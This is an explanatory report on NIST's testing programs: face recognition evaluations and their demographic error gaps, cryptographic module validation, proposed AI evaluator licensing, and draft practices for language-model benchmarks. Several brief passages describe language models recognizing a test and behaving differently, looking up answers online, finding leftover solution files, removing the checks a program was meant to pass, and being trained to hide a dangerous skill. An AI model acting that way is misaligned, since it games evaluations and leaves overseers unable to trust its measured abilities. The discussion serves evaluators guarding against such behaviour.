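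MNIST eventually became too easy. Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods at about 99.87%, which leaves 13 errors in 10,000 digits. Yadav and Bottou calculate that a difference of four errors can be enough to call one model better than another, so a new model would have to correct nearly a third of the remaining errors without adding any. A curator could reasonably retire a test at that point, even if its rankings had been sound until then. The 50,000 lost digits happened to provide a way to check whether scores had become inflated. A curator can plan for such a check, and do it sooner, by holding back part of the original sample and occasionally running the leading models on it.

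## Face recognition algorithms run on hidden images

Several contestants in the 1992 handwriting contest wanted NIST to run the next test itself, as it now does for face recognition. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they never see, which makes this NIST's fullest audit of submitted software. The test was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) until 2023, when NIST split it in two, as Biometric Update reported in *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations*. The Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE) tests software that identifies people in pictures. The other program, FATE, tests software that judges other things, such as a person's age or the quality of a photograph.

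FRTE covers two main tasks. In one-to-one verification, the software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person, as a phone does when it checks its owner's face. In one-to-many search, it compares one photograph with a gallery of enrolled faces, as when police look for a suspect among mugshots.

Algorithms have become far more accurate at both tasks. *Industry faces up to NIST challenge for better biometrics* (Jackson, 2007) gives error rates for software set to accept one impostor in a thousand. The only algorithm in the 1993 test, which was held before NIST's own tests began, wrongly rejected 79 of every 100 pairs of images of the same person. The figure fell to 54 in 1997 and to an average of 20 in NIST's 2002 test. In search, NIST reported that the share of attempts that failed to find the right face fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. It credited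 the improvement to convolutional neural networks, the family that includes LeNet-5.

### How a developer takes part

A developer first signs an agreement. The 2021 version, NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test*, prohibits anonymous entry and calls for signed paper originals with business cards attached. Entry is free and open to developers worldwide.

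NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, the page for a related test on video, describes how developers prepare and submit their software. They wrap their algorithm in a programming interface that NIST publishes, so that NIST can give every entry the same commands. They run it through a validation package, encrypt the result and send NIST a link. The algorithm arrives as a compiled library, machine code that NIST can run without seeing how the developer wrote it. NIST promises to use the library only for the test and not to share it without permission.

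NIST runs the submitted software library on its own computers. The software turns each photograph into a template, a list of numbers that represents the face, and compares two templates to produce a similarity score. NIST knows which photographs show the same person, so it can count the mistakes. NIST doesn't train or adjust the software on its images.

NIST publishes all the results online under the developer's name. A developer can withdraw without leaving a record only before NIST receives the software. This rule prevents the selective publication that Chatbot Arena allowed. A developer may also submit to each main track only once every four calendar months, according to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016). Each published score reveals a little about what works on the secret images, so a developer who could submit every day might slowly tune an algorithm to them.

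Under the agreement, the submitted software "need not be used in a production system or be commercially available", so a company can submit a prototype and sell different software. NIST's score applies to the library it received, and a buyer has to find out whether the product contains the same one.

NIST does not certify the software or recommend purchases, and developers who use the results must state that NIST does not endorse them. Developers still advertise their rankings. In August 2026 the French company Idemia announced that it had placed first in every mugshot search scenario, including one with 12 million people in the gallery, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Facephi publicized its sixth place among 390 algorithms in one category, for faces turned by up to 45 degrees, according to Biometric Update's *Japan’s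 tech giants, Facephi, Innovatrics climb NIST face biometrics ranks*. There are so many categories that many companies can find one in which they rank well, but buyers can also look up their weaker results, which are public.

This advertising probably helps explain why companies submit to voluntary tests. They also want to reach potential customers. NIST says it designed the tests to help US government and law enforcement agencies decide where and how to use face recognition.

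### Where the images come from

NIST was already using sequestered data in its 2006 test. The images come mostly from the government's own work and include mugshots, portraits from immigration benefit applications, visa photographs, and pictures of travelers at the border. NIST (2018) put the main dataset for the search test at 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people.

The test needs this many photographs because the errors that matter are rare. If software makes no mistakes in n independent comparisons, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 3/n. To show that software confuses two strangers less than once in a million comparisons, NIST would need about three million such comparisons without an error. Few universities or companies have that many reliably labelled faces that developers have not already used for training.

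The number of entries has also grown. Neurotechnology, which competes in the tests, reported 728 one-to-one algorithms from 267 developers between February 2017 and March 2023, and 451 entries in a later summary table that lists one algorithm per developer. In August 2025 NIST closed its face and iris tests for several weeks to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. New images also limit how far developers can tune their algorithms to the old ones.

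### Two error rates and a threshold

A similarity score means little until someone chooses a threshold, T, above which the system declares a match. Two kinds of mistake are then possible. The system can match photographs of two different people, or it can fail to match two photographs of the same person. The corresponding error rates are

false match rate = (pairs of different people scoring T or more) / (all pairs of different people),

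false non-match rate = (pairs of the same person scoring below T) / (all pairs of the same person).

Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, to zero if the software rejects everybody, but raises the false non-match rate. A developer can therefore make either rate as low as it likes by letting the other rise.

Thresholds from different products can't be compared either, because each developer chooses its own scale. In Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides by the NIST researcher who had examined the handwriting data, four algorithms compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart:

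| Algorithm | Score | False match rate at that score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia, 2024 | 6803.72 | below 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| Paravision, 2025 | 0.4118 | below 1 in 2 million | strong match |
| NEC, 2014 | 0.562 | 1 in 500 | failed match |
| Cogent, 2014 | 2521 | 48 in 100 | failed match |

Paravision's score of 0.4118 is strong evidence that the two faces belong to one man, while NEC's score of 0.562, though higher, is much weaker evidence. A score of 0.9 would not mean a 90% chance of a match.

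A useful requirement for face recognition thus has to state the highest acceptable false non-match rate, the false match rate at which to measure it, the kind of photographs to use, and which strangers to compare. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) cites a study for the Department of Homeland Security in which pairing people of the same age, sex and race produced about 100 times as many false matches as pairing people at random. A vendor who tests on random pairs could honestly report one false match in a million for software that makes one in ten thousand on pairs matched on those traits.

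### Why searching is harder

In a search, the software has many chances to make a false match. Suppose its false match rate is 1 in 10,000 and the gallery holds 10,000 people. If a stranger to the gallery is searched against it, and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63.

A false match rate that seems strict for unlocking a phone would produce a false match in 63% of such searches. The rate would have to be about one in a million to bring that chance down to 1%, or about one in 1.2 billion for a gallery of 12 million people.

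NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that the formula doesn't fit some search algorithms, because they do more than repeat a one-to-one comparison. Grother and colleagues found several whose false alarm rate hardly changed with the size of the gallery. NIST therefore measures searches directly. It searches for people who are not in the gallery and counts how often the software returns anyone above the threshold, which gives the false positive identification rate. It also searches for people who are in the gallery and counts how often the software misses them.

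Police often search without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, and a person looks through them. Every search for someone outside the gallery therefore returns false candidates, so the false positive rate is 100% by design, and the reviewer has to reject them. NIST's test does not measure how well reviewers do this, and Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often do it poorly.

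### The 2019 study of demographic differences

In December 2019 Grother and colleagues published a study of whether face recognition software works equally well across demographic groups. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, drawn from mugshots, immigration applications, visas and border crossings. The mugshots had race labels, but the other photographs had only country of birth. The researchers used country of birth as a rough substitute for race, limiting the comparison to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

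Most of the algorithms had error rates that differed between groups, and the differences were much larger for false matches than for missed matches. False match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. On the good-quality application photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. In the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

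False non-match rates usually varied between groups by a factor of less than three, and which groups had higher rates depended on the type of photograph. In the mugshots, Black people had the lowest rates. In the border pictures, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates. Police take mugshots with equipment and lighting meant to suit every skin tone, while border officers have little time and less control over the light. A better camera can prevent many false non-matches, but false matches occur even between excellent photographs.

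Several algorithms from China had low false match rates on East Asian faces. This fits the idea that software does best on the kinds of faces that were common in its training data, much as the classifier trained on Census workers' digits did best on digits written by Census workers. The study did not test this explanation. NIST had no access to the training data, and the researchers did not try to relate errors to skin tone.

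Many academic studies set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups have the same false match rate, and then compare the false non-match rates. A real system normally has one threshold for everybody. Grother and colleagues point out that the academic method therefore hides the difference in false match rates, which is larger than the difference in false non-match rates. They also complain that many people had cited two studies of software that guesses a person's sex as evidence about face recognition, which is a different task.

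Both sides of the public argument could cite the study. NIST's announcement, reproduced in Price's (2019) *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, stressed that searches produced more false positives for African American women and that such errors could lead to false accusations. It added that the most equitable search algorithms were also among the most accurate. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, relied on that second point, arguing that the most accurate technologies had "undetectable" differences between groups and that this called claims of inherent bias into question.

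The association cited a real finding but described it too broadly. The undetectable differences were in false positives, in search algorithms from about six developers, and NIST had measured them on a single database of 1.6 million mugshots. These results show that a developer can build search software without a large gap, but not that a police department or a shop has bought it.

Grother and colleagues wrote partly for policy makers. They noted that nobody had formally specified how large a difference any biometric application could tolerate, so a legislator who wanted to set a limit had plenty of measurements but no agreed number.

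An international standard from 2024 requires two summary measures of how error rates differ between groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* sets out both measures, neither of which has a pass mark. The first divides the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. If four groups have 1, 1, 1 and 16 false matches per 100,000 comparisons, the geometric mean is (1 × 1 × 1 × 16)^(1/4) = 2, and the measure is 16/2 = 8. The second is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality.

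### Recent results and the world outside the test

*NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the accuracy gaps between the leading algorithms were narrowing and that vendors were competing on tasks such as matching faces in profile. In October, NIST began requiring new entrants to the search test to first reach a minimum accuracy in one-to-one comparison, according to *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026).

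The demographic differences persisted as of September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026). Grother's slides from June show results for an algorithm from the company Innovatrics, with its threshold set for about one false match in 33,000. Among men aged 20 to 35, it confused two men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, two born in Vietnam once in 1,600, and two born in Ghana once in 1,550. By the formula above, a search of 1,550 Ghanaian men for another Ghanaian who was not among them would produce a false match about 63% of the time, compared with about 6% for the same search among Polish men.

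NIST's leaderboard slides, last updated in December 2025, show an even larger gap. One search algorithm produced false positives for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for Eastern European women. The slides also show a 19-fold gap for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's false positive rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

Some of this comes from the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women. The software therefore had about 3.4 times as many chances to confuse an East Asian woman with someone from her own region. If false positives rise in proportion, correcting for this leaves about a 60-fold gap. The gallery held only 10,675 West African women, so on the same assumption their 19-fold gap would grow to about 50-fold in a gallery with equal numbers. These estimates are rough, but they show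 why NIST warns against applying its false positive rates to other galleries.

The photographs are another reason for caution. Grother says that face recognition works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable lighting, sharpness, resolution and head position. Within that range, it works very well. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself into a gallery with 12 million other people, then searched for it with later pictures. Algorithms found the portrait from photographs taken more than a decade later, and even from one in which his head was turned 90 degrees. Most of the algorithms failed to find it from some other pictures.

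Outside its operating range, the software can produce false matches as well as miss people. Two strangers can receive a high similarity score when an image is very small, such as 32 by 24 pixels, or when a head is turned to the side, so a blurred picture from a security camera can produce a confident match with the wrong person. The 2019 study used no surveillance video or images from the internet, and one critic quoted in it said that NIST's tests "don't translate to everyday scenarios". Grother and colleagues replied that their border pictures were far from ideal and that many government systems use high-quality portraits. NIST has since added a test on video of people who are not cooperating with the camera, which addresses part of the criticism.

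The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its shops, and the Federal Trade Commission found that the system had generated thousands of false-positive matches. In December 2023 the commission barred the company from using such systems for five years. A good NIST score could not have guaranteed a better outcome, because NIST's tests don't cover a shop's cameras, the photographs on its watchlist or what the staff do after an alert. Grother and colleagues advise owners to test their algorithm on their own images.

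### Does the method work for language models?

FRTE is an obvious template for testing other kinds of AI because it has hidden data, a neutral operator, hundreds of participants and public results. Sceptics reply that its success is weak evidence that NIST can test language models. They argue that face recognition has definite answers, that the government had special data, and that NIST has fallen behind private and academic benchmarks in almost every other area.

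Face recognition tests have unusually definite answers, because two photographs either show the same person or don't, and government records usually settle which. The ground truth is still imperfect. Grother notes that some apparent false matches in the search test occur because one person is registered under two identities, and that identical twins cause others. When the software makes very few errors, these cases can account for a noticeable share of them.

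Some work by language models is just as easy to check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a calculation is right. Where the answer is a matter of judgment, TREC suggests that a test can still rank systems reliably even though the judges disagree. TREC is less useful for absolute questions, such as whether a model is persuasive enough to be dangerous or knows enough to help someone build a weapon. The sceptics are right about those questions, because neither a ranking nor a record in a government database settles them.

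Face recognition is also a narrow task. An algorithm takes in photographs and returns a number, so NIST can run every entry in the same way. A language model's score can depend on the wording of the question and the tools and time it is given. A model might also recognize a standard test and behave differently during it. Secret questions help prevent models from answering from memory, but they don't solve these other problems.

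The lesson about thresholds still applies to the safeguards that make a language model refuse harmful requests. These safeguards can let a harmful request through or block a harmless one, and a developer can reduce either error by allowing more of the other. Just as a false non-match rate is incomplete without a false match rate, a report that a model refused 99% of harmful requests is incomplete unless it also gives the number of harmless requests refused at the same setting.

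NIST's face recognition tests have relied on data the government already had. It collects photographs when people apply for visas or are arrested, which has given it millions of labelled faces. It has no comparable collection of unpublished questions for language models, but a test organizer does not need to own the data beforehand. NIST paid assessors to create the answers for TREC, and its AITE program, announced in 2026, asks outside organizations to supply datasets that nobody else can get.

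The harder problem is getting enough questions. Experts have to write and check most good ones individually, so a test might have 500 instead of millions. If a model makes no dangerous mistakes on 500 questions, its true rate of dangerous mistakes could still be as high as about 0.6%, by the same 3/n rule. That may be enough to compare two models, but it is a weak guarantee for a system that answers millions of people.

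The sceptics have a point about whether NIST can keep pace. Chatbot Arena, MMLU, SWE-bench and FrontierMath all came from outside NIST, as did the version of MNIST that researchers used. The sceptics suspect that FRTE's main advantage over public face datasets is that developers can't easily cheat on it. But this is a good reason to want such a test for language models, whose public benchmarks are easy to cheat on. NIST could keep other people's questions secret and run the models on them, roughly as in AITE, so it would not need to invent the best questions itself. The sceptics' proposal that the government should pay private and academic groups to develop benchmarks would fit well with this.

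The biggest difference between testing face recognition and testing language models may be who runs the software. Face recognition companies give NIST their software, and NIST runs it on its own machines, so the test photographs never leave NIST. Developers of the leading closed language models usually offer access through their own servers. To test a model that way, NIST has to send the company its secret questions and trust it not to keep them. Open-weight models don't have this problem, because NIST can download them and run the test itself.

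## Accredited laboratories for cryptographic modules

Federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use products validated by NIST, so a vendor without a validation is largely shut out of the government market. By contrast, a company whose software does badly in NIST's face recognition tests can still sell it to a federal agency. Encryption vendors pay private laboratories to test their products, and NIST reviews the laboratories' reports. Of all NIST's testing programs, this one comes closest to the licensing that some members of Congress want for AI evaluators.

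### From standard to purchase

The laboratories test cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and manages the keys. Each module must meet FIPS 140-3, a federal standard with four security levels. Level 1 suits ordinary software, and the higher levels add requirements such as physical protection against tampering.

Before testing cryptographic modules, a laboratory needs accreditation, which is formal recognition that it is competent to run a given kind of test. NIST grants this through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program (NVLAP). The laboratory sends its results to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), which NIST runs with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. If the reviewers accept the report, the module goes on a public Active list for five years, and agencies may buy it for new systems. Modules validated under the older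 standard, FIPS 140-2, can stay on the list only through 21 September 2026. After that, agencies may use them only in systems they already have.

The module's encryption algorithms go through a separate and much simpler test. The Advanced Encryption Standard, for example, has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data. NIST can therefore generate new inputs, compute the correct outputs and compare them with the product's, and it has automated this process. Memorizing old test inputs doesn't help a product pass, because new ones are easy to generate. The number of checks can be large. Geomys, which maintains a cryptographic module for the programming language Go, received an algorithm certificate with 3,366 rows, covering many algorithms in many operating environments.

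A module can encrypt correctly and still leave a copy of the key where an attacker can read it, so module validation also covers the design, the handling of keys and the documentation. Much of this can't be checked by a computer against known answers. The laboratory has to examine documents as well as run the product, and the reviewers have to decide whether the laboratory's account is convincing.

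### One product in the queue

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from a project that tracks security certificates, follows an Intel product called the FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module. By the time a module reaches this queue, the laboratory has finished testing and sent in the full set of documents with a signed letter recommending validation, as NIST's *Modules In Process* explains. Intel's module then went through these stages:

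| Stage | Start | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 7 June 2025 | 250 |
| Under review | 12 February 2026 | 50 |
| Laboratory answers the reviewers' comments | 3 April 2026 | 40 |
| Reviewers check the answers | 13 May 2026 | 1 |

The submission reached the final stage on 14 May 2026, after at least 341 days. It spent nearly three-quarters of that time waiting, and the reviewers had the file for only 51 days. They returned it with comments that took the laboratory 40 days to resolve, which suggests that the review is more than a formality. The review needs to be substantive because the laboratory is judging its own customer's product.

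The laboratory must pay NIST's fee before a review can begin, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. In 2026, NIST charges between $16,000 and $19,000 for a new module, depending on the security level, and adds $3,000 or $4,000 if the report takes extra time because it is complicated or poorly prepared. The basic fee at Level 1 has doubled from $8,000 in 2019, but NIST's fee is still a small part of the total cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, a market study of hardware that stores encryption keys, estimates that the whole process costs $200,000 or more, including the laboratory and consultants, and takes 18 to 30 months.

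### The backlog

NIST warned of a "significant backlog" in June 2022. The consultancy Corsec published monthly waiting times in *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*. For modules under the new standard, the wait was 647 days in October 2023, 620 in December and 728 in May 2024. For modules under the old standard, it stayed at about 400 days.

The queue has probably shortened since then. NIST planned to review 24 submissions a month from January 2025, according to atsec, a testing laboratory. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) lists 244 modules in process on 24 July 2026, and sec-certs counted 217 on 10 August. At 24 a month, 217 modules would take about nine months, close to the 250 days that Intel's module waited. The comparison is rough because some of the 217 were already under review. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) also reports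 progress on the backlog, though Archer writes for a vendor with a module in the queue.

NIST explains that people do much of the review by hand, while vendors submit many modules and release new versions quickly. It expects more pressure from the move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses algorithms designed to resist future quantum computers. Vendors that add these algorithms to their products need new validations.

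In May 2024 NIST announced interim validation, in which reviewers examined a module less rigorously and the certificate lasted two years instead of five. Products reached buyers sooner, but a vendor that wanted the five-year certificate still needed a full review. atsec objected that the lighter review gave less assurance and so defeated part of the purpose of certification. The option closed on 1 December 2024.

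Automation would be a more lasting remedy. NIST began a project with industry in September 2021 with the notice *Automation of the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)*. Laboratories would submit their evidence as structured data, and software would check whatever does not need a human reader. The project has moved slowly. In September 2025, NIST (2025) still described module validation as "heavily manual, out of sync" with the speed of the industry. In March 2026, NIST (2026) published the final version of a report on the project's status as of September 2024.

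The delay comes from the part of the job that requires judgment. NIST automated the algorithm tests because it could compute the correct answers. Accrediting more laboratories would not by itself have shortened the wait, because they all send their reports to the same reviewers.

### Certified but out of date

A certificate applies to a particular version of a module in a particular environment. When somebody finds a vulnerability, the vendor issues a patch, and security agencies tell everyone to install it promptly. But the patch may change the module or its environment, and the product is then no longer the one NIST validated. NIST calls this a dilemma for federal users, who often can't install a patch immediately and keep the certificate.

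A module that waited 728 days for review and then kept its certificate for the full five years would be about seven years old when the certificate expired. The delay also holds back new features. Version 1.26.0 of the Go module was available, but programmers who needed validated cryptography could not use it. Geomys could not yet submit it for validation because it was waiting for a separate certificate for the module's source of randomness.

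NIST has tried to reduce the problem by matching the review to the size of the change. In 2026 a vendor pays $2,500 for a submission that fixes a publicly catalogued vulnerability, $5,500 for a larger update and at least $16,000 for a new module. The lighter reviews help, but a patched version still has no certificate until it passes one.

### What AI certification would need

NIST could copy this system for AI only if AI models resembled cryptographic modules in several ways, and the resemblance is currently weak.

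A certificate has to apply to something that stays the same. A cryptographic module has a version number and a defined boundary, but a model on a developer's own servers can behave differently under the same name after the developer changes its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. An open-weight model is easier to identify because an evaluator can specify the exact file. However, anyone can train a downloaded copy further, and the certificate would not cover the altered version.

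The evaluator also needs written criteria for passing. FIPS 140-3 comes with an international standard that sets out test requirements, so that different laboratories check the same things. The nearest equivalent for advanced AI is in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill that would have evaluators assess whether the largest developers keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh that risk, taking account of probability and size.

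This pass mark leaves a great deal to the evaluator's judgment. Suppose that a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and that the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. On a simple reading, the model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. One competent evaluator might estimate 1% and another 4%, and they would reach opposite verdicts without either having made an identifiable mistake. Such disagreements mostly cancelled out in TREC's rankings, but they would not in a pass-or-fail verdict.

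Competence is hard to certify for the same reason. An accreditor can test a laboratory by giving it a module with a known fault to find. It could test AI evaluators in a similar way, by training a model to hide a dangerous skill and asking them to find it. That would show whether they can find faults the accreditor thought of. It would be weaker evidence that they can find faults nobody has seen yet, which are a large part of what worries people about new models.

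Finally, someone has to decide which updates require a new test. An engineer can often read the changed code in a cryptographic module and judge what it affects. Nobody can reliably read the changes that further training makes to an AI model's parameters, so the safe course is to repeat the tests. That is much less practical for a review that takes months than for automatic tests. If an AI model had to wait 341 days for its certificate, as Intel's module did, its developer would probably have replaced it by then.

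The FRONTIER Act would avoid some of these difficulties by having evaluators assess the developer more than the individual model. They would examine a company's safety framework, management and monitoring, and report at least every six months. A company changes more slowly than its models, but a favourable report on the company is weaker evidence that any particular model is safe. The bill leaves the criteria for a "substantial modification" to later regulations.

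### Proposals for AI evaluators

The most cautious proposal is the *VET Artificial Intelligence Act*, which Senators John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, and Shelley Moore Capito, a Republican, introduced in July 2025. It would give NIST a year to write voluntary guidelines for how developers and outside evaluators test AI systems. An advisory committee would then recommend qualifications for evaluators and advise whether existing accreditation programs could cover them. The Commerce Secretary would also study whether NVLAP-accredited laboratories could evaluate AI. Under the bill's deadlines, the committee's recommendations could arrive as late as 27 months after enactment, and Congress or the Commerce Department would still have to act on them.

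This bill requires an outside evaluator to show "financial independence" from the developer. The definition leaves unclear whether a fee for the evaluation itself would count against that independence, though the encryption laboratories earn their income from such fees.

An earlier version of the VET Artificial Intelligence Act passed the Senate Commerce Committee, according to MeriTalk. PolicyRisk's *VET Artificial Intelligence Act* records that the new version gained two more sponsors in February 2026, but LegiScan's *US SB2615* lists no action after the bill was referred to committee.

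The FRONTIER Act would go further and require evaluators to have a license. A draft from June 2026 had CAISI license them, as ArcaMax reported, and would also have put CAISI into law. By July the sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had given the job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have to submit their own benchmarks and methods for approval, whereas for encryption the government sets the requirements and the laboratories apply them. An evaluator could lose its license if models it had verified proved not to be acceptably safe, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that Congress's auditors would report every year on whether evaluators were independent of the industry. The bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's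 *US HB9925*.

Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published in October 2026, evaluators would instead register with the Commerce Department and need no license. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators would certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

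Bullock's prediction is plausible. Encryption laboratories face the same temptation, but they are accredited and NIST reviews their work, and Anthropic's draft includes neither safeguard. The draft also falls short of the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company would revise the draft to make clearer that states should keep a role in setting such standards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and calls the response inadequate.

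AI licensing need not create a backlog like the one for encryption modules, though speed is the best argument for doing without licenses. The encryption backlog arose because officials review every report on hundreds of products. The FRONTIER Act's licensed evaluators would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. If ten companies qualified and each received two reports a year, the Commerce Department would read 20 reports annually, fewer than the 24 encryption modules that NIST planned to review each month. Each AI report would be much harder to judge, however, and the department would need people who could tell a careful evaluation from a lenient one.

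## Draft rules and statistics for language-model benchmarks

NIST has begun to write down what careful benchmark evaluation involves, which officials need to know to tell careful AI evaluators from lenient ones. On 30 January 2026 CAISI released a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), and in February NIST published AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. AI 800-2 is probably the closest NIST has come to benchmark requirements for language models, but its practices are voluntary.

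The draft covers tests that software can score without a person judging each answer. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop AI systems, use them or test them for others. The practices reflect CAISI's experience of testing frontier models with American companies. They are grouped into three parts: choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results.

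### Choosing what to measure

Evaluators should start by writing down their objective. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that this means recording how they will use the results and which underlying ability, or construct, they want to assess. A bank choosing a customer-service chatbot has little use for a model's score in graduate physics, even if that score is the easiest to find. The objective also determines whether average performance is the right measure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that CAISI allows risk assessments to look at a model's best or worst behaviour instead.

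The next step is to pick a benchmark and document whether it measures the ability directly or is only a proxy. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, directly measures how well a model repairs known bugs in open-source projects, but it is a proxy for how useful the model would be to a company's programmers, who also have to work out what the problem is. CAISI also asks evaluators to consider contamination at this stage. It considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks whose answers are checkable and stable over time, and less suited to subjective tasks and tasks that a person and a model do together.

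The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and gives more detailed advice to third-party evaluators. Government bodies from nine countries, including the United States, and the European Union issued it in July. It recommends that evaluators read some of the test questions themselves and check that the benchmark is not saturated, meaning so easy for the leading models that it no longer separates them. They should also find a baseline, such as human performance, so that they can tell whether a score of 10% is good or bad. The network also warns that deciding to automate can distort the choice of subject by drawing evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily.

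### Running the test

The second part of the draft covers the evaluation protocol, which is everything the evaluator does between choosing the questions and obtaining a score. CAISI gives four principles for designing one. Comparability means the scores of different models can be compared fairly. External validity means the test resembles real use. The other two are cost control and performance optimization, which means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until a model does as well as it can.

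These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes the test conditions equal, but the prompt may work well for one model and poorly for another. NIST's face recognition tests largely avoid this problem because developers tune their software before they submit it. For language models, the International Network recommends always scoring outputs the same way but letting prompts differ when the aim is to measure what each model can do.

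An evaluator who tries twenty prompts and reports the best score makes the same error as a developer who entered twenty versions in Chatbot Arena. The network calls tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends dividing the benchmark into three separate sets, with two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and 20–30% for the reported result. It describes these shares as rules of thumb and says that a large benchmark would not need to set aside so much for tuning.

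Smith reports that CAISI considers the decision whether to allow internet access during a test especially important, because a model may look up the answers. The network's examples of other shortcuts include finding a solution file left in the test environment and removing the software checks that a program was supposed to pass. It advises evaluators to switch off internet access unless the task needs it, to read transcripts of the model's work, and to have another language model scan those they have no time to read. If a language model does the scoring, they should compare a sample of its judgments with human ones.

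Different companies' versions of the same open-weight model can differ materially in ability, for example because one company has compressed the parameters to save money, so evaluators should record the provider along with the other settings. The network also tells them to compare early results with scores published by the developer or others, and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a badly configured model, but evaluators who look for errors only when their results differ from the developer's will tend to agree with the developer.

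### Reporting the result

In the third part, CAISI asks evaluators to give a confidence interval or standard error with each score, and to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total. It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. Evaluators should claim only what the test can support. For example, a test can support the claim that "the model answered 80% of these questions correctly with these settings", but not that "the model understands science".

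If developers followed all these practices, readers could see when a company had copied a rival's score from an old document. But developers with something to hide are the least likely to follow them voluntarily.

The comment period on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The International Network was already citing the initial draft as its main foundation in July, so evaluators in other countries may be following advice that NIST has not finalized.

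### Two questions behind one score

The advice to report a standard error doesn't specify which quantity the error applies to. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a language model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions.

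Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, so suppose that a model answers question i correctly with probability p_i. With n questions, its benchmark accuracy is the average of p_1 to p_n. Generalized accuracy is the average of the same probability over all the questions that might have been in the benchmark. The evaluator estimates both in the same way, by asking each question K times and taking the share of correct answers. The uncertainty is different, however. If the runs are independent and the questions are a random sample, then

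(standard error for benchmark accuracy)² = W / (nK),

(standard error for generalized accuracy)² = B / n + W / (nK).

W is the average of p_i(1 − p_i), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single question, and B is the variance of p_i across questions. The second formula has an extra term because a different draw of questions would have been easier or harder.

If a model always answers 80 of a benchmark's 100 questions correctly and never answers the other 20 correctly, every p_i is either 1 or 0, so W is zero. The benchmark accuracy is 80% with no sampling error, because the model would get the same score if it took the benchmark again. But the variance between questions is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the standard error for generalized accuracy is √(0.16/100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 72% to 88%.

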